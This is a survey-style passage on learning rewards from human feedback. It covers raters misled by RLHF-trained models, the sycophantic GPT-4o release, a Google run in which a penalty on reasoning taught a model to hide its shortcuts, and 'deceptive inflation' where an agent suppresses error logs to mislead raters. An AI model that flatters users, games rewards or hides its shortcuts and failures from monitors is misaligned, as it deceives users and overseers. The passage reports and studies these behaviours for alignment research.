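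Raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the results. Error rates rose for 71 to 90% of the raters, depending on the task and reward, which means the increase wasn't caused by a few gullible people.

### Doubts about the experiment

The reward for programs is the easiest part of the experiment to criticise. A developer who had 34 tests for a problem would use them all, and rewarding programs for passing the two easiest is likely to produce programs that do nothing more. Wen and colleagues checked how well their rule imitated the raters, and found a correlation of 0.59 between its verdicts and the raters', nearly as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another. The result therefore applies to designers who rely on quick human checks, and much less to those with thorough automatic tests. When the researchers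 trained on true correctness instead, the outputs became more correct, and people mistook wrong ones for correct ones far less often.

Raters also had only three minutes to judge answers about passages that take about a quarter of an hour to read, and they were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect would remain if they had an hour. Wen and colleagues reply that much of the feedback AI companies use comes from anonymous users who may spend only a minute on it. They acknowledge other limits, including that they tested only two kinds of task, didn't compare raters of different ability, and asked only whether each output was correct.

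It is also unclear whether the model had any internal sign that its answers were wrong. The researchers tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, but it did little better than chance. A similar probe had been almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. The model here may represent its errors in some other form, or it may have learned which arguments and programs win approval without representing them as wrong.

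Both the reward model and the raters contributed to this failure. For reading questions, the policy trained on a reward model's scores and may have learned some of its behaviour from that model's errors. But the results held up when people judged the outputs, unlike those for overoptimised summaries.

Evaluation assistance suits this problem because many of the errors were easy to check once someone knew where to look. A helper could search the passage for each quotation and flag the invented ones, as some of Bowman and colleagues' participants did by hand. It could also write harder tests than a rater has time to write. However, Wen and colleagues note that most research on assistance hasn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors. Saunders and colleagues did so with planted flaws, and raters with critiques still missed more than half of them. Training a policy on assisted judgements would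 also reward errors that neither the rater nor the helper catches.

### A flattering version of ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of its model GPT-4o that was noticeably sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the model reached the public.

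OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

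A small change in weighting can be enough to reverse what training favours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer gets 1.0 from the main signal and 0.2 from users' thumbs, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on users' thumbs, the total reward is:

(1 − w) × main reward + w × thumbs reward

When w, the weight on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, is 0.3, the honest answer scores 0.76 and the flattering one 0.69. Raising w to 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.72 to 0.68. Reinforcement learning will then move the policy towards flattery, even though the main signal still has more weight than the users' ratings.

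OpenAI doesn't report how much each change contributed, so the new signal was probably one cause among several. In its first statement, quoted in the user forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Users did tend to like the agreeable answers, so this was not mainly a failure to predict human reactions. A thumbs-up records whether someone was pleased with an answer at that moment, but OpenAI also wanted answers to be honest and good for the person. Its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy.

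The tests before release had much the same weakness. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The problem was that the model pleased people too much, which a test of whether they liked it could not detect. The model also did well on automatic tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

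Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later.

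OpenAI then changed how it approves models. It said it would:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user tests look good
- add tests for sycophancy to the approval process
- give more weight to experts' impressions from using a model
- let some volunteers try certain models before release
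- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to change the model's training and standing instructions. By then 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Most of these measures concern the decision to release a model, and they don't prevent training from favouring flattery. Evaluation assistance might help with that, because a critic could alert a rater working for OpenAI when an answer praises a bad plan or leaves out an obvious risk. But a user who presses thumbs-up mid-conversation isn't trying to apply OpenAI's guidelines and may not welcome a critic's objection. The designer would have to treat that feedback as information about what users enjoy, and get judgements about good advice from somewhere else. The expert testers had noticed something wrong even without assistance, but OpenAI overruled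 them.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Designers can read it for signs of reward hacking, which is often easier than finding the hack in long code. In October 2026, Google described a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to this reasoning too. The run was not part of training any model Google released.

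Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted on LessWrong by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

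The 61% refers to how often the model used certain words, not to how many shortcuts it took openly. If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent ones rose from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. A designer who monitored only the words would have concluded that shortcuts were falling fast.

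In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model discussed its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. That supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the change, though two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model.

The judgement that shortcuts are bad was correct, but the model was also penalised for admitting to them, and it could avoid that penalty by saying less. Flattery and weak raters were not to blame. The robot hand had likewise learned to look right to the camera, but in Google's run, training also removed evidence that had been available before.

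That makes the failure harder to catch with evaluation assistance, since a critic that reads the model's reasoning would find less and less to report. If the designer trained the policy on the critic's objections to that reasoning, the critic would become the source of the penalty. A critic that examined only the solutions would avoid this, and Google's analysis shows that solutions can contain signs of hacking that the reasoning leaves out. But the critic would still have to recognise each shortcut from the solution alone.

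## What choices can and cannot reveal about preferences

More comparisons would have helped with some of these failures but not others. More thumbs-up ratings, for example, would only have confirmed that users enjoy flattery. To find the most that feedback can achieve, theorists assume the designer has an unlimited amount of it and ask whether only one reward could have produced it. If several could, no learning method can identify the right one from that feedback. The ambiguity matters only if those rewards would lead an agent to behave differently.

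### Differences that do no harm

The question is older than reward modelling. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches someone act and looks for a reward that would explain their behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward. As Leike and colleagues note, a reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every action equally good.

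Many differences between rewards are harmless. Doubling every reward, like adding a constant, doesn't change which answer is best. A less obvious case is potential shaping, which assigns each situation a number, called its potential, and adjusts the reward for each step:

new reward = old reward + γ × potential after the step − potential before the step

Here γ is the discount applied to later rewards, or 1 if there is none. Suppose γ is 1, home and the office have a potential of 0, and the park has a potential of 5. Walking from home to the park adds 5 to the reward, and walking on to the office subtracts 5. Every route from home to the office has the same total reward as before, so the best route doesn't change.

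*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which aspects of a reward function cannot be determined from each kind of feedback. If a rater compares whole episodes and follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, unlimited comparisons determine the reward except for potential shaping and the rewards of events that can never happen. Neither affects the best policy, provided the agent stays in the same environment.

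This result depends on raters making mistakes. Suppose outcomes A, B and C are worth 10, 9 and 0. A rater who never errs would choose A over B and B over C, whether B were worth 9 or only 1. The difference matters when an agent has to choose between B and a coin toss between A and C, which is worth 5 on average. The agent should choose B if B is worth 9 and the coin toss if B is worth 1. A rater who follows the Bradley–Terry formula makes fewer mistakes when outcomes are further apart in value, so the rate of mistakes can be used to work out the gap. Such a rater picks B over A 27% of the time if B is worth 9, but only about once in 8,000 comparisons if B is worth 1.

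Unlimited comparisons would be enough to reveal a rater's preferences if they all came from one person with fixed preferences, who saw everything that mattered and made mistakes at exactly the rates the formula assumes, but real raters don't meet these conditions.

### Liking tea or choosing badly

Someone who picks tea over coffee every morning may like tea and choose well, or dislike tea and choose badly. Both explanations predict exactly the same choices, even though the second sounds absurd.

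Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward plus a planner, a rule that turns the reward into actions, including mistaken ones. They proved that any reward can explain any behaviour with a suitable planner. For example, a person's choice of tea fits any reward if their planner picks tea whatever the reward is. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even if the system knows what they would do in every situation.

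Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. In the sensible explanation, tea has a reward of +1 and the person picks the option with the highest reward, while in the absurd one, tea has a reward of −1 and the person picks the option with the lowest. Inserting two minus signs turns any explanation into its opposite, so the two programs are almost equally long, however complicated the person is. A system that relied on simplicity might therefore try to maximise what the person hates.

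"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues that some useless explanations of a person's behaviour are shorter than the sensible one. For example, a program could reproduce everything the person does and set the reward to zero. The sensible explanation is longer because it also has to identify the person's mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A program can predict this effect without classifying it as a mistake.

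This second argument is less certain, and Armstrong and Mindermann present its conclusion as a conjecture. A person's goals and biases may be very complicated and still be the shortest explanation of their behaviour. But the problem of the two minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how well they choose, and that it can't learn these from observation alone. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree on when someone is being irrational.

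### How much a system has to assume

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, suggest that fairly modest assumptions may be enough to infer preferences from choices. They assume that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. They also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the system already knows the person's goals in some tasks. Either of these further assumptions counts against the explanation that someone who chooses tea always picks the worst option.

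What a system infers about someone's preferences still depends on which bias it assumes they have. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A system that knows people underestimate how long work takes can infer that the student wanted to finish on time. If it instead attributes the delay to a weakness for short-term rewards, it might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so the student can enjoy writing it again.

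The researchers tested their approach on simulated agents with known biases navigating a simple map. Learning an agent's bias from data could work better than assuming the wrong one. But learning the bias required a neural network that planned less accurately than an exact method, and the loss from poor planning was much larger than the gain from learning the bias.

Economists face a similar problem, because choices alone can't separate what people want from what they believe. Someone who takes an umbrella may hate getting wet or may expect rain. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions tennis, where the server's goal is known. The server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Knowing this reward makes it easier to infer the server's beliefs.

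Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose the more general assumption that people's mistakes come from using limited time and attention sensibly. A person in a hurry may choose carelessly, but saving effort doesn't explain why anyone would pick the worst option every time. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered this idea and thought it would be extremely difficult to apply.

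According to *Human irrationality* (2021), the particular ways people are irrational carry information about what they want, so a system with a correct model of their biases can learn more from them. But wrongly assuming that people are rational can leave a system with a worse estimate of their preferences than it had before observing them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reports a similar result for people who are still learning a task. In general, a system can infer only these learners' preferred action in each situation, unless their mistakes also reveal how they rank the other actions.

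In reward modelling, raters are told to pick the better output, and the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that they usually do. That assumption is enough for learning someone's taste in tea, but not when raters make systematic errors. If they consistently favour confident answers, for example, their choices don't show whether they value confidence or mistake it for accuracy.

Asking people what they want may help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible people who would leave identical records of past behaviour but want different things. Any method that uses only the records will be wrong about at least one of them at least half the time, however long the records are. A reliable statement from the person would distinguish the two cases, but the designer would have to assume that it is reliable.

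### Pooling people who disagree

Designers usually combine comparisons from many people. Suppose 60% of raters rank three outputs A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each output wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard reward modelling ranks outputs by this average, known in voting theory as the Borda count, if every pair is equally likely to be compared. Here the Borda count puts B first, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards put B about 0.3 above A, so the reward model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

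B may still be a reasonable choice, since everyone ranks it first or second and 40% of raters rank A last. But the designer may never have decided to use the Borda count, and the outcome depends on which pairs the raters see. If they compared only A with B, A would win.

The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%. A would then win with 60%.

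Comparisons also don't show how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. So the chatbot learns to leave out the grants, even though this information matters greatly to the minority of users with low incomes.

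Suppose, with invented numbers, that when the assistant mentions the grants, 80% of users lose 1 point and the other 20% gain 20. The average is a gain of 3.2 points. If the 20% gained only 2 points, the average would be a loss of 0.4. In both cases, 80% of users vote against mentioning the grants and 20% vote for it, so the comparisons are identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, even unlimited comparisons can't identify which option has the higher average benefit.

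The same problem arises when raters follow different instructions. In a set of comparisons published by Anthropic, some raters judged which answer was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on both kinds of judgement scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. One trained only on harmlessness did so 4% of the time, but was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers.

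To address this, the researchers had the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that people disagree or are applying different criteria. When the researchers ranked answers by the low end of the range, the share of harmful answers preferred fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This helps where a designer wants to avoid answers that some raters strongly reject, but it wouldn't help the low-income students, since most users dislike the information those students need.

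*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that RLHF can produce useful policies, but that the learned reward isn't a measure of people's welfare because it depends on how the method combines people's answers and on which outputs they compared.

### Differences that raters don't notice

Pooled comparisons can produce the wrong ranking even if everyone wants the same thing. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) considers raters who notice some differences more easily than others. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. B's advantage over C is obvious, so raters prefer B 88% of the time. A's advantages take careful reading to notice, so raters prefer A to each of the others only 60% of the time.

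The majority is right about every pair, but A's average is 60% and B's is 64% (the average of 40% and 88%). The fitted reward model therefore ranks B above A, and more comparisons under the same conditions won't correct this ranking.

Raters may split evenly on a pair of outputs because the two are equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that few raters notice. The Bradley–Terry formula gives both outputs nearly the same reward in either case. Xing proved that comparisons alone can't generally separate how good the outputs are, how much attention raters pay, and which output they would favour by default.

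Attention also determines how many comparisons a designer needs. When attention is low, the number required to tell which of two outputs is better grows in proportion to:

1 / (attention² × difference in reward²)

Halving raters' attention therefore quadruples the number of comparisons needed, and with no attention, no number is enough. Choosing more informative pairs can't make up for low attention if raters give those pairs no more of it, but evaluation assistance can help if it draws their attention to differences they would otherwise miss.

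Xing also found patterns in Chatbot Arena votes that no single set of scores could reproduce, beyond what chance would explain. Both uneven attention and disagreement among users would produce such patterns, so the votes don't show which is responsible.

### Judging from part of what happened

Raters cannot see some differences however carefully they look, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who see only part of what an agent does. In its main example, an agent installs software and the rater reads a log of the results. The agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log.

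Suppose that skipping a program is worth 0, a visible failure to install it is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6, because it leaves a problem nobody knows about. If the log doesn't mention the program, the agent may have skipped it or hidden a failure. A rater who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure values this log at −0.6, well above the −5 for a visible failure. Training then teaches the agent to hide failures. The rater would discourage this only if they believed that more than five in six such logs concealed a failure.

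Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation, because the agent makes raters overestimate its work. Raters who are too suspicious cause a different failure, which they call overjustification. Suppose a successful installation normally produces no message, but the rater assumes that silence means the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to produce a long, detailed log that the user would rather not read. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

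They proved that if the policy that looks best to raters isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the one that looks best must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and that raters choose sensibly given their beliefs, so real raters could do worse. The people who accepted wrong programs after a few simple tests were in a similar position, since they saw only the results of those tests.

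A designer who knew exactly what raters believe could correct for some of this. In four small simulated cases, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a method that accounted for the rater's limited view found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the comparisons hadn't fully determined the reward. When an installation succeeds, for instance, the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so comparing logs can't show whether the user minds the suppression. Lang and colleagues suggest that raters might examine some cases in full, or question the agent about what they can't see.

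### An accurate reward model and a bad policy

Even if raters see everything and judge it correctly, a reward model with a very low average error can produce a bad policy, because training pushes the policy toward the few outputs that the reward model overrates.

Suppose the reward model is right about every answer except one, which the starting model writes once in 10,000 times. That answer should get −10 but gets +10, and every other answer gets 0. The average error over the starting model's answers is only 0.002, but a policy trained purely for reward would write the bad answer every time.

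The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model may not prevent this. With the penalty's weight β set to 1, training multiplies the bad answer's probability by e^10, or about 22,000, before rescaling. After rescaling, the policy writes the bad answer 69% of the time.

A low enough average error guarantees a good policy. If the starting model has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing each possible answer, an average error of 0.00001 means no answer's score is wrong by more than 0.1. But a language model can write so many different answers that most are far rarer than that, and the required accuracy soon becomes impossible to reach or even measure.

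A change of environment creates a similar gap. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or Y with equal chance, and both are worth 1. A system that learns only the action's average value can't rule out that X is worth 101 and Y −99. If the action always leads to X in a new environment, the learned reward may be wrong by 100. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for many kinds of feedback, including demonstrations, the learned reward can take any value wherever the new environment works differently. Comparing short pieces of behaviour can distinguish X from Y, but it can't reveal the reward of anything that was impossible during training.

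### Systems that stay uncertain about the goal

A system could keep track of every reward function that fits the evidence instead of settling on one. Assistance games build this uncertainty into the task. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out the best-known version in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities based on what the person does.

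Suppose a machine assigns a 60% probability to its owner wanting tea and 40% to their wanting coffee. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one is worth −1, and asking a question first subtracts 0.1. Making tea without asking is worth 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2 on average, while asking first is worth 1 − 0.1, or 0.9. The machine should therefore ask unless one drink is more than 95% likely to be right. A machine that treated its best guess as certain would make tea without asking.

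The person can also act in ways that inform the machine. Leike and colleagues point out that it is much easier to tell a machine that you want coffee at 8 every morning than to make it at that time for several days while the machine watches. In an assistance game, the person chooses actions partly to show the machine what they want, and the machine takes this into account when it interprets them.

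In their 2018 proposal, Leike and colleagues objected that assistance games require the designer to specify how likely every possible reward is, instead of specifying the reward itself, and that the result depends on getting this right. They also objected that the best solution prescribes how the person should behave, which no designer can enforce, and that if people could observe their own reward, as the game assumes, they could simply tell the machine what it was. They still took from assistance games the ideas that an agent can pursue a reward it doesn't fully know and that finding efficient ways to communicate intentions is a central part of the problem.

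Computing good strategies has become easier since then. Earlier experiments used at most about ten possible goals, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10^400 in a building game like Minecraft. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that full planning is still too slow while the machine is acting, but solves the game exactly when one step can resolve the machine's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods that, over many rounds, approach at least 63% of the reward of the best fixed joint strategy. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee more unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false.

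These results make assistance games more practical but don't answer the objections from 2018. The machine still needs a correct account of how people's actions depend on their goals, so the tea drinker problem applies here too.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

All the results so far assume that people already have preferences for a system to discover. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic are known for the view that people often construct their preferences when they have to choose. If so, a person's answer may depend on how someone asks the question, and there may be no earlier preference for it to match.

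Some evidence supports this. Most people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but on day 30, some take the $100 immediately. The order of questions can change what people say they value. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe an experiment by Slovic and Amos Tversky on a well-known puzzle about risky choices. Some people changed their minds after reading an argument for the other side.

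Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences come from reasons and values, such as honesty or health, which people weigh against each other in a particular situation. Sometimes the weighing doesn't settle which option is better. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither and yet not find them equally good. If the person did find them equally good, an extra dollar on one side should decide the matter, and it probably wouldn't. A reward model has to give each option a number, so it can't represent two options that are neither ranked nor equal.

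One proposal is that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, negotiated and agreed on by the people affected. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that interacting with an AI system can itself shape what people want. A high approval rating therefore can't show whether a system that satisfies people's stated preferences is respecting their choices or has influenced them to want what it provides.

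One reply is that reward modelling doesn't need a complete account of what a person wants. Leike and colleagues aimed only to let a user communicate their intentions for a particular task, and assumed that a system could learn those accurately enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to compare everything on a single scale. A person who wants a simulated robot to do a backflip has a clear enough goal, even without a settled view on liberty and wealth.

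Another reply is that some judgements deserve more weight than others. Xing's target is what a rater would conclude after considering all the relevant information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise favour giving more weight to decisions people make after longer thought. Such judgements give the designer a steadier target than quick clicks, but careful people can still reach different conclusions depending on which arguments they hear first.

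In recursive reward modelling, how much a rater's choice reveals about their preferences depends on what they are judging. When a critic reports a bug, the rater can run the program to check. When a helper explains why one plan for a city is better than another, its choice of what to mention may partly create the preference that the next system learns. The designer could test for this by giving different raters the same facts in different orders, or from different helpers, and checking whether their judgements differ.

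## Written criteria, and what they reveal about a reward model

A comparison shows which output a rater preferred but not why. A designer who wants to discourage flattery can collect thousands of comparisons in which the blunter answer wins, and still not know whether the reward model has learned to penalise flattery or something that often goes with it, such as exclamation marks. Since 2022, designers have therefore given more of their feedback as written criteria for a good output, which a language model applies to each output.

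### Ten principles in place of thousands of labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic developed an early and extreme version in *Constitutional AI*, training an assistant to avoid harm without any human judgements of which answers were harmful. Their previous assistant had learned from human comparisons and often refused to answer controversial questions, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. The new one learned to avoid harm from roughly ten written principles, called a constitution, but still learned to be helpful from human comparisons.

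1. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer in the light of a principle drawn at random, and rewrites it. It may repeat this several times.
2. The researchers train a model to imitate the final versions.
3. This model writes two answers to each of many harmful requests, and a language model chooses the one that better fits a principle.
4. The researchers combine these choices with the human comparisons of helpfulness, fit a reward model to all of them, and train the policy by reinforcement learning as usual.

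In one example of the first step, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then critiques its answer, noting that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and rewrites it to advise against getting into the wifi.

Unlike a helper in recursive reward modelling, the model makes the judgement itself, and people only choose the principles. Written principles make the goal much easier to inspect than tens of thousands of comparisons, whose combined effect nobody can summarise. Anyone can read ten principles and object to one of them, and the designer can change the goal by editing a sentence instead of collecting new comparisons.

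Crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to ones trained on human judgements of harm, but this doesn't show that the model was a better judge than people. The researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasion, so part of the improvement may come from asking for something different. Bai and colleagues also admitted that their choice of principles was fairly ad hoc, and thought a wider group should revise them.

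### A rubric for each question

General principles miss what a particular task requires. "Be helpful and accurate" doesn't specify that an answer about sudden chest pain should advise calling an ambulance. Many designers now use a separate rubric, or list of criteria, for each prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat constitutions and rubrics as the same kind of object. Both set out what matters, but a constitution is written before anyone has seen the request, while a rubric is written for that request.

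Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models this way on medical and scientific questions at the data company Scale AI. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. It labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version of the method, the grader checks every criterion separately, and the reward is:

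reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The researchers set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. Suppose the chest pain question has one criterion of each kind, so the total weight is 2.9. An answer that misses only the important one, a list of other warning signs, gets 2.2 / 2.9, or 0.76. An answer that misses only the essential one, the advice to call an ambulance, still gets 0.66. With fixed weights, it is hard to score an answer low enough when a single omission ruins it. Gunjal and colleagues got better results by showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single score.

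They also compared ways of producing the reward, using HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors.

| How the grader scored answers during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

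In the main experiments, rubrics improved on direct scoring by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, but by only 7% on a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench itself grades by rubric, which probably favours models trained on rubrics. Model-written rubrics worked as well as human ones, but only when the model could draw on a good answer.

### Where people still enter

Human comparisons are still used. Sodhi, Li and colleagues wrote in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (OpenAI, March 2026) that reward models, which learn from millions of human judgements, had been the main way to align models with what users want. They added that graders with written rubrics had been checked only lightly, against a small set of human preferences. It is less clear how other leading laboratories divide the work between people and AI graders.

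Some published training methods also mix graders with automatic checks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict how software and other environments respond to an agent. Its reward gives 90% of the weight to a grader with a five-part rubric and 10% to programs that test whether a prediction is right. The programs are included to limit reward hacking. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that such mixtures can work better than either kind of reward alone.

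People also help to train the graders. A grader that only has to pick the better of two answers can be right by luck. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba found that when leading models picked the right answer, their stated reasons were flawed in roughly 20 to 30% of cases. One grader correctly preferred an account of the French Revolution, but it did so for the account's structure and missed the historical errors in the other. The team therefore rewarded graders both for choosing correctly and for giving the same main reasons as a person, which improved the graders' accuracy. Because written critiques are expensive, the researchers also trained a model to predict the extra reward when no person had written a critique.

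In an experiment from October 2026, people's only task was to compare answers. Huang, Wang and colleagues (*RSI Arena*, 2026) gave ten AI agents six days each to turn the same base model into an assistant, with the agents choosing the data and writing the training code. Website visitors then voted on pairs of answers, and each agent had three more days to improve its model using the votes. Eight of the ten models moved closer to the manufacturer's own assistant, after an adjustment for length and formatting.

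In the first round, the longer answer also won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. The median answer from the model that improved most grew from 61 tokens to 508. An agent that reads only votes has to guess whether people wanted more information or just more text, which a written criterion could have made clear.

### Turning a reward model into a rubric

A designer with a reward model can also try to find out what criteria it has learned. Sodhi and colleagues developed Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), which searches for a rubric that leads a grader to the same choices as the reward model.

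1. One language model, the writer, produces candidate rubrics.
2. A second language model, the grader, uses each rubric to compare pairs of answers.
3. Each rubric earns a reward according to how closely the grader's preferences match the reward model's.
4. The writer trains on these rewards by reinforcement learning. Its next prompt also draws on what worked and what failed in earlier attempts.

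The objective is to minimize the average KL divergence between the two models' predictions, so confidence matters as well as which answer is rated better. Suppose the reward model gives an 80% chance that the first answer is better. A rubric that leads the grader to give 60% adds 0.09 to the divergence for that pair, while one that leads it to give 20% adds 0.83.

The team applied ARGO to two reward models for chat answers. One had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. Its rubric ranked relevance first, then concrete deliverables such as code, lists and names, with accuracy lower down. It rated deliverables highly "even if" they had "minor inaccuracies". The rubric also favoured answers that accepted the user's premise and sounded confident, and penalised excessive caution.

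The other reward model had learned from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. Its rubric favoured answers that gave exactly what the user asked for, with few extras and no invented details. It penalised an answer for falsely stating that an email had been sent, and favoured refusals under 60 words. The two groups had also seen different prompts and answers, so the rubrics don't differ only because the people did. Still, Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on the ordinary users' preferences could amplify flattery, as happened with GPT-4o.

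A third reward model compared web pages that had the same content but different designs. Its rubric gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one example, it rated the better-looking page higher even though that page's buttons were broken. The reward model may have predicted its raters' judgements correctly, because the designer had asked them to compare only the pages' appearance. The researchers suggest adding a separate reward for working features, which is more promising than collecting more comparisons of appearance.

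### How far to trust the extracted rubric

For the ordinary users, rubrics fitted to the reward model's preferences agreed with the reward model on about 76% of new pairs, while rubrics fitted directly to people's original choices agreed with it on about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out inconsistencies in people's choices, which makes the pattern easier to learn. But this measure of accuracy favors rubrics fitted to the reward model, and it doesn't show how well either kind of rubric predicts what people prefer.

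An agreement of 76% also leaves about a quarter of the reward model's choices unexplained, and guessing would match half of them. A rubric can also match the choices for the wrong reason. If answers with code tend to be longer, a rubric that credits code may fit a reward model that mostly rewards length. A designer should therefore test each criterion, for instance by lengthening an answer without adding code and checking whether the reward model scores it higher.

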